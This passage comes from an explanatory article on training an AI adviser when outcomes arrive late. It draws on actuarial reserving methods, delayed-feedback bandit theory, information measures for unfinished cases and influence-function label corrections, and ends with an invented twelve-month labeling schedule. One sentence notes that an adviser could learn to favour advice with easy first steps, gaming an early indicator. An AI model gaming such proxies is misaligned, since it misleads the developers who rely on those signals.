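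| 20 | 0.59 | 133.7 | 140 |
| unlimited (chain ladder) | 1 | 150 | 150 |

Z applies only to failures still to come. Bornhuetter-Ferguson sets Z to zero, but Q4's own data still has a weight of 0.4 in its total, because the total includes the 60 failures that have already happened. In general, the data's weight in the total is F + (1 − F)Z, which is 0.76 when the standard deviation is 20.

In 1976 the actuary Gunnar Benktander proposed a simpler compromise, which is to apply Bornhuetter-Ferguson twice. The first result, 126, becomes the new prior, and the second is 60 + 0.6 × 126 = 135.6. Repeating this many more times would lead to the chain ladder's 150. *Credible Claims Reserves* (2000) compared the three methods in a simple statistical model and found that Benktander's almost always had a smaller mean squared error than the other two and was almost as precise as an exact Bayesian calculation.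 In the formula, Benktander's method sets Z equal to F, which is right for Q4 if the prior's standard deviation is about 13.5. Hürlimann's *Credible Loss Ratio Claims Reserves* derives a practical weight that minimizes the error, rather than fixing the weight in advance.

Choosing the standard deviation is the hard part. One approach is to estimate it from how much the cohorts differ. Their projected totals have a standard deviation of about 22. Chance alone would produce about 14, and subtracting the variances leaves a standard deviation of roughly 17 for real differences between cohorts. Z would then be about one half and the projection 138. But the estimate of 17 comes from only four cohorts, one of which is Q4 itself, so any standard deviation from 10 to 30 would be defensible.

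The choice also affects the training labels. If 126 is right, Q4's 940 silent pieces have an average remaining risk of 7.0 percent. The average rises to 8.5 percent if the figure is 140, and to 9.6 percent if it is 150.

The same kind of formula can apply to the delay pattern. *Exponential Seniority Weighting Chain-Ladder Reserving* (2026) updates each development factor as new growth ratios arrive, giving more weight to ratios that start from large counts. A developer who suspects that delays are changing could update the factors this way instead of keeping them fixed or replacing them after one odd quarter.

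### What delay costs a learner

Theorists measure the effect of delay by *regret*, the reward a learner loses compared with always making the best single choice. *Online Learning under Delayed Feedback* (Joulani, György and Szepesvári, 2013) found that how much delay increases regret depends heavily on whether the rewards follow a fixed probability distribution.

In a stable world, each option has a fixed average reward, and delay adds a one-off penalty. The learner can keep choosing an option until one of its results arrives, and it doesn't matter which choice that result belongs to. For each inferior option, the extra regret is at most

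Δ × G

where Δ is how much worse the option is and G is the largest number of its results that the learner is waiting for at any time. Suppose the developer is choosing between two advisers whose failure rates differ by 1 percentage point. With 4,000 pieces of advice a year and a twelve-month wait, G is at most 4,000, so the delay costs no more than 40 extra failures however long the advisers run. Using the worse adviser for ten years would cost 400.

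In an adversarial world, rewards can change in any way, and delay multiplies regret. Joulani and colleagues' method runs a separate copy of the learner for every outstanding result, so each copy sees only a small part of the data. If regret would normally grow with the square root of the number of choices, it grows by a further factor of √(G + 1), or about 63 here. *Delayed Bandits* (Esposito, Masoudian and colleagues, 2023) summarizes later research that put the best achievable rate at about √((K + d)T), for K options, T choices and a delay of d choices. With two advisers, delay still multiplies regret by about 45. With 4,000 kinds of advice, the factor is only 1.4, because learning about so many options is slow even without a delay. Markets and clients change, but less adversely than this theory allows, so the penalty for an AI adviser probably lies between this case and one in which the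 pattern of rewards stays fixed.

Joulani and colleagues also assume that the delay does not depend on the result. This is not true of advice, where failures show up sooner than successes. Han (2026), in *Regret without Optimal-Arm Feedback under Reward-Dependent Delays*, gives an extreme example of an option whose failures all appear immediately and whose successes never appear. The option succeeds half the time, but the average of its observed results is zero. Han's method counts every missing result as a success. This differs from the error of recording silent cases as successes, because the method uses the resulting figure only as an upper limit on how good the option could be. The learner keeps the lowest limit it has found for each option and spreads its choices among the options that could still be best.

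This works as long as the missing results cannot hide the whole difference between options. Han proves that when they can, there are cases in which no method works, because two situations with different best options produce the same reports.

The penalty for delay can also rise when options share features, as different pieces of advice do. Schlisselberg, Zhang and Mansour (2026), in *Near-Optimal Stochastic Linear Bandits with Delay*, study a learner that estimates the value of each option from n features. If the delay is unrelated to the result, the penalty doesn't depend on n. If the two are related, the penalty grows with √n, so 100 features make it about ten times as large. Language models are far more complicated, but they too learn about one piece of advice from others. *Linear and Neural Dueling Bandits with Delayed Feedback* (2026) proves a guarantee for learners that see only which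 of two answers a person preferred. The guarantee weakens in proportion to the delay the learner is set to tolerate.

Early indicators can reduce the harm from delay under conditions similar to those for a surrogate index. In Esposito and colleagues' model, each choice leads at once to one of S visible states, such as "on schedule" or "behind", and the loss comes later. Once the learner has seen enough final losses for a state, it uses their average immediately for new cases in that state. If the link between state and loss is stable, S replaces d in the rate above whenever S is smaller. With two states, a delay of 4,000 choices then counts as a delay of two. If the link can change arbitrarily, the states do not improve the worst case. *Non-Stationary Delayed Bandits with Intermediate Observations* (2020) also relies on a stable link. It lets a book's popularity change over time but assumes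 that someone who downloads the book is always equally likely to read it. An adviser that learns to set easy first steps changes the link between the first step and the final result.

*Impatient Bandits* (Zhang, Baldwin-McDonald and colleagues, 2025) applies a weighted version of the idea at Spotify to recommend new podcasts that people will still be playing two months later. The model starts from a prior based on older shows and updates its forecast of each new show's 60-day listening daily. It also tracks how uncertain each forecast is, so that three good days for one show don't lead it to stop recommending the others too soon. The method extends the trust formula to dozens of correlated measurements. A live test showed significant benefits, and Spotify adopted it.

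### How much an unfinished case reveals

Gaikwad asks how many delayed cases a learner needs to match a given number of finished ones. This depends on η(W), the share of the uncertainty about a label that is resolved on average after an observation window W. Uncertainty here means entropy, which for an event with probability p is −p ln p − (1 − p) ln(1 − p).

If Q4's final failure rate is 15 percent, the entropy of each label is 0.423 on the first day. After three months, the 6 percent of pieces that have failed have none left. The other 94 percent have a 9.6 percent chance of failing, with an entropy of 0.316. The average remaining entropy is 0.94 × 0.316 = 0.297, so

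η = (0.423 − 0.297) / 0.423 = 0.30

Only 6 percent of the cases have a label, but 30 percent of the cohort's information is already available, mostly from cases that have no label yet. That share rises to 58 percent at six months and 82 percent at nine months.

Gaikwad defines the *Delay Complexity Dimension* as d/η(W), where d is now the Vapnik–Chervonenkis dimension, the largest number of examples that the available models can label in every possible way. In the hardest cases, a learner that wants an error rate within ε of the best possible needs at least on the order of

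d / (η(W) × ε²)

examples. By this measure, 1,000 Q4 cases at three months are worth about 300 finished ones.

That is a limit on what any learner could achieve, and actual learners may fall short of it. Gaikwad's matching result assumes an *oracle* that gives the learner the true probability of each label, given the case's features and the fact that no label has arrived yet. For Q4 the oracle would supply the 9.6 percent, which the developer actually has to estimate from a delay model. Errors in that estimate add directly to the final error. Even with the oracle, Gaikwad proves a match only where η is at most about 2.5 times the share of cases with labels. In Q4, η is five times that share, and it is not known whether any method can extract all that information.

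In Gaikwad's simulations, methods that discarded unfinished cases or treated them as negatives stayed about 2.5 percentage points above the best possible error rate, even with 6,400 examples. More data reduced the noise but did not correct the bias in the labels. Using the oracle's labels brought the gap to zero, as did the inverse-probability weights of survival analysis.

Waiting for every label can also be a mistake. Gaikwad considers a project with a fixed deadline T, in which labels become more accurate with waiting but a longer wait leaves fewer usable cases. A bound on the excess error is

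C₁ν₀²e^(−2bW) + C₂d / [n(1 − W/T)]

Here ν₀ is the share of wrong labels with no wait, b is how fast the labels improve, n is the number of cases, and C₁ and C₂ are constants. As W grows, the first term falls and the second rises. A moderate wait beats immediate labels when early labels are plentiful but poor, and improve quickly. In a simulation, excess error fell from 6.8 percentage points with no wait to almost nothing at the best window, then rose again with longer waits.

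That result comes only from synthetic data. Gaikwad also used about 16 million Criteo clicks, where the estimated η rose from about 45 percent after 12 hours to 98 percent after 30 days. Longer windows always helped there because the dataset is a fixed archive, so waiting does not reduce the number of examples. The Criteo results support the claim that silence carries information, but they cannot be used to test the claim about the best window.

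A developer who retrains continuously faces a similar trade-off between information and relevance. Multiplying η by a recency weight gives a rough guide to a case's value. If relevance falls by a fifth each quarter, a Q4 case is worth 0.24 at three months, 0.37 at six, 0.42 at nine and 0.41 at twelve, so waiting the last quarter gains little. If relevance halves each quarter, the case is worth most at three months. The best time to use a case therefore depends on how quickly the adviser changes as well as how slowly the results arrive.

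### Noise that remains after the wait

A final label can still be too noisy to settle which adviser is better. For two failure rates p₁ and p₂, the number of finished cases needed in each group is about

(1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

The 1.96 limits false alarms to 5 percent, and the 0.84 gives an 80 percent chance of detecting a real difference. For rates of 11 and 10 percent, the formula gives about 14,750 cases per group. Two advisers splitting 1,000 pieces of advice per quarter would need more than seven years to reach that number, and the results would take another year. Telling 15 percent from 10 takes only about 680 cases per group.

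Looking early makes the noise worse. If the delay pattern is the same for both advisers, rates of 11 and 10 percent appear as 4.4 and 4.0 percent after three months, and the comparison needs about 39,500 cases per group. This developer would need about 20 years to collect that many, so waiting for final results is much faster. A company that gave 100,000 pieces of advice per quarter could collect enough cases in one quarter, so looking early would give it an answer nine months sooner.

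Investment advice is noisier still. Suppose an adviser's portfolio beats the market by 2 percent a year on average, with a tracking error of 10 percent, meaning that the yearly difference from the market has a standard deviation of 10 percentage points. The expected t-value, the usual measure of how far a result stands out from chance, is

(2 / 10) × √years

The expected t-statistic reaches 2, the conventional threshold, after 100 years. At that point the adviser would still have about a 50 percent chance of missing it, and an 80 percent chance of success requires nearly 200 years. Measuring monthly doesn't help, because shorter periods shrink the gain more than the noise.

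It is natural to hope that a million clients could replace a hundred years, but if they all hold the same portfolio, they share one result. Partial overlap also does a lot of damage. If any two clients' results have a correlation of r, then n clients provide as much information about the average as

n / (1 + (n − 1)r)

independent ones. With r = 0.01, a thousand clients are worth 91 and a million are worth 100. More varied advice helps more than more clients do. An adviser with 25 unrelated strategies, each as good as the portfolio above, would reach a t-value of 2 in four years.

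Assigning clients at random to two advisers in the same months removes the noise that both groups share, but not shocks that affect one adviser's favourite recommendations. If only the new adviser likes bank shares, a banking crisis will look like a difference in skill, however many clients each has. Having more clients doesn't shorten the wait for results either, as Zhang and colleagues stress about Spotify.

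Shared shocks should also reduce how much we trust Q4's early results, because the formula for Z assumed that failures were independent. If shocks triple the variance of the count relative to its Poisson value, Z becomes F/(F + 3β). With a prior standard deviation of 20, Z drops from 0.59 to 0.33 and the projection drops from 140 to 134. In a cohort of 1,000, a correlation of 0.002 between clients is enough to triple the variance.

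### Revising an update already made

By the time a piece of advice fails, the developer may have trained several versions of the model on its provisional label. The cleanest fix is to correct the label and retrain from the beginning, but this is expensive for a large model. Defer and similar advertising methods instead add a second copy of the case with the correct label. In Li and colleagues' method, late conversions change only the delay model, which improves future updates but leaves the original one in place.

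Another approach calculates how the model's parameters would have differed if the label had been right from the start. Statisticians call the tool an *influence function*. For a model trained to the minimum of its average loss on n cases, the change is approximately

(1/n) × H⁻¹ × Σ [gradient with old label − gradient with new label]

The gradient is the direction in which a case pushes the parameters. The Hessian, H, measures how sharply the loss curves around the minimum. In directions where the loss curves steeply, the other cases hold the parameters in place, so correcting a label moves them less.

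A model with a single parameter, Q4's overall failure rate, shows how accurate the formula is. Suppose the developer recorded the 940 silent pieces as successes and trained the model to predict 6 percent. If five of those pieces later fail, the formula raises the prediction to 6.5 percent, as retraining would. If 45 fail instead, which is what the chain ladder projects by the end of March, the formula gives 12.4 percent, while retraining would give 10.5. The error arises because the formula assumes that the curvature stays the same, which is reasonable only for small corrections.

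Ding, Fang and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing Delayed Feedback in Conversion Rate Prediction via Influence Functions*, applied the method to neural networks. Calculating H⁻¹ directly would have taken far too long, so they found the change by solving an equivalent optimization problem with ordinary training software. They also added a small penalty to keep the calculation stable, because H may not have an inverse. On Criteo data, the correction achieved about 85 percent of the improvement from retraining with all the conversions known by the test date. For one network, the correction took 14.8 seconds, compared with 1,351 seconds for the original training.

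Their networks were small and learned from a fixed set of clicks. A language model in reinforcement learning is a harder case, because training often stops well short of a minimum and the model produces its own data. If a wrong reward made the adviser recommend more low-start loans in January, its February training examples will contain more of those loans. An influence function can estimate the direct effect of the wrong reward, but it doesn't replace the February examples with those a better adviser would have produced. Correcting past rewards also brings back the incentive problems of retroactive rewards.

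Accurate provisional labels make large corrections rarer. If silent Q4 cases are labeled 0, every later revision is upward, so the errors accumulate. With a label of 0.096, upward and downward revisions cancel on average, provided that figure is accurate.

### One piece of advice over twelve months

The settings in the following schedule are invented for illustration, and a developer would need to choose its own. The schedule follows an average piece of Q4 advice. The prior is 110 failures with a standard deviation of 20, the delay pattern is the usual one, and the recency weight falls by a fifth each quarter. The cohort's counts after three months are also invented, and they match the projection of 140.

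| Age | Known failures in Q4 | Failure label if this piece has not failed | Recency weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Day 0 | 0 | 0.110 | 1.00 |
| 3 months | 60 | 0.085 | 0.80 |
| 6 months | 100 | 0.045 | 0.64 |
| 9 months | 127 | 0.015 | 0.51 |
| 12 months | 140 | 0 | 0.41 |

The developer uses the label to account for both missing events and how much it trusts Q4's early results. At three months, for example, it expects 80 more failures among the 940 pieces with no reported failure, so it labels each of those pieces 0.085. Only recency changes a case's weight, so the developer does not discount the case a second time for being unfinished.

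On day 0, the developer stores the advice, the version of the adviser that gave it, and the probability with which that version chose it. The developer can use the stored probability to reweight the case later, when a newer version would choose the same advice more or less often. If every piece of advice were labeled 0.110, the adviser would not learn which advice is better, so any useful differences between labels at this stage have to come from a judge's estimates.

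At three months, the label falls to 0.085. It would have fallen to 0.069 in a cohort that matched the prior, but Q4's bad start keeps it higher. If the piece then survives the year, the label reaches zero in three more steps, and the last step is so small that the developer could postpone it until the next full retraining.

If the piece fails in month seven, its label goes from 0.045 to 1 at once and stays there. The developer corrects the old update or includes the new label in the next training run, using the recency weight for the advice's age. In the same quarter, 26 other pieces of Q4 advice fail and 873 survive. The 27 failures raise the labels by a total of about 26, and the small reductions for the survivors add up to about the same amount. If the upward revisions keep outweighing the downward ones, the labels have been too optimistic, and the developer should change the prior or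 the delay pattern before training on them again.
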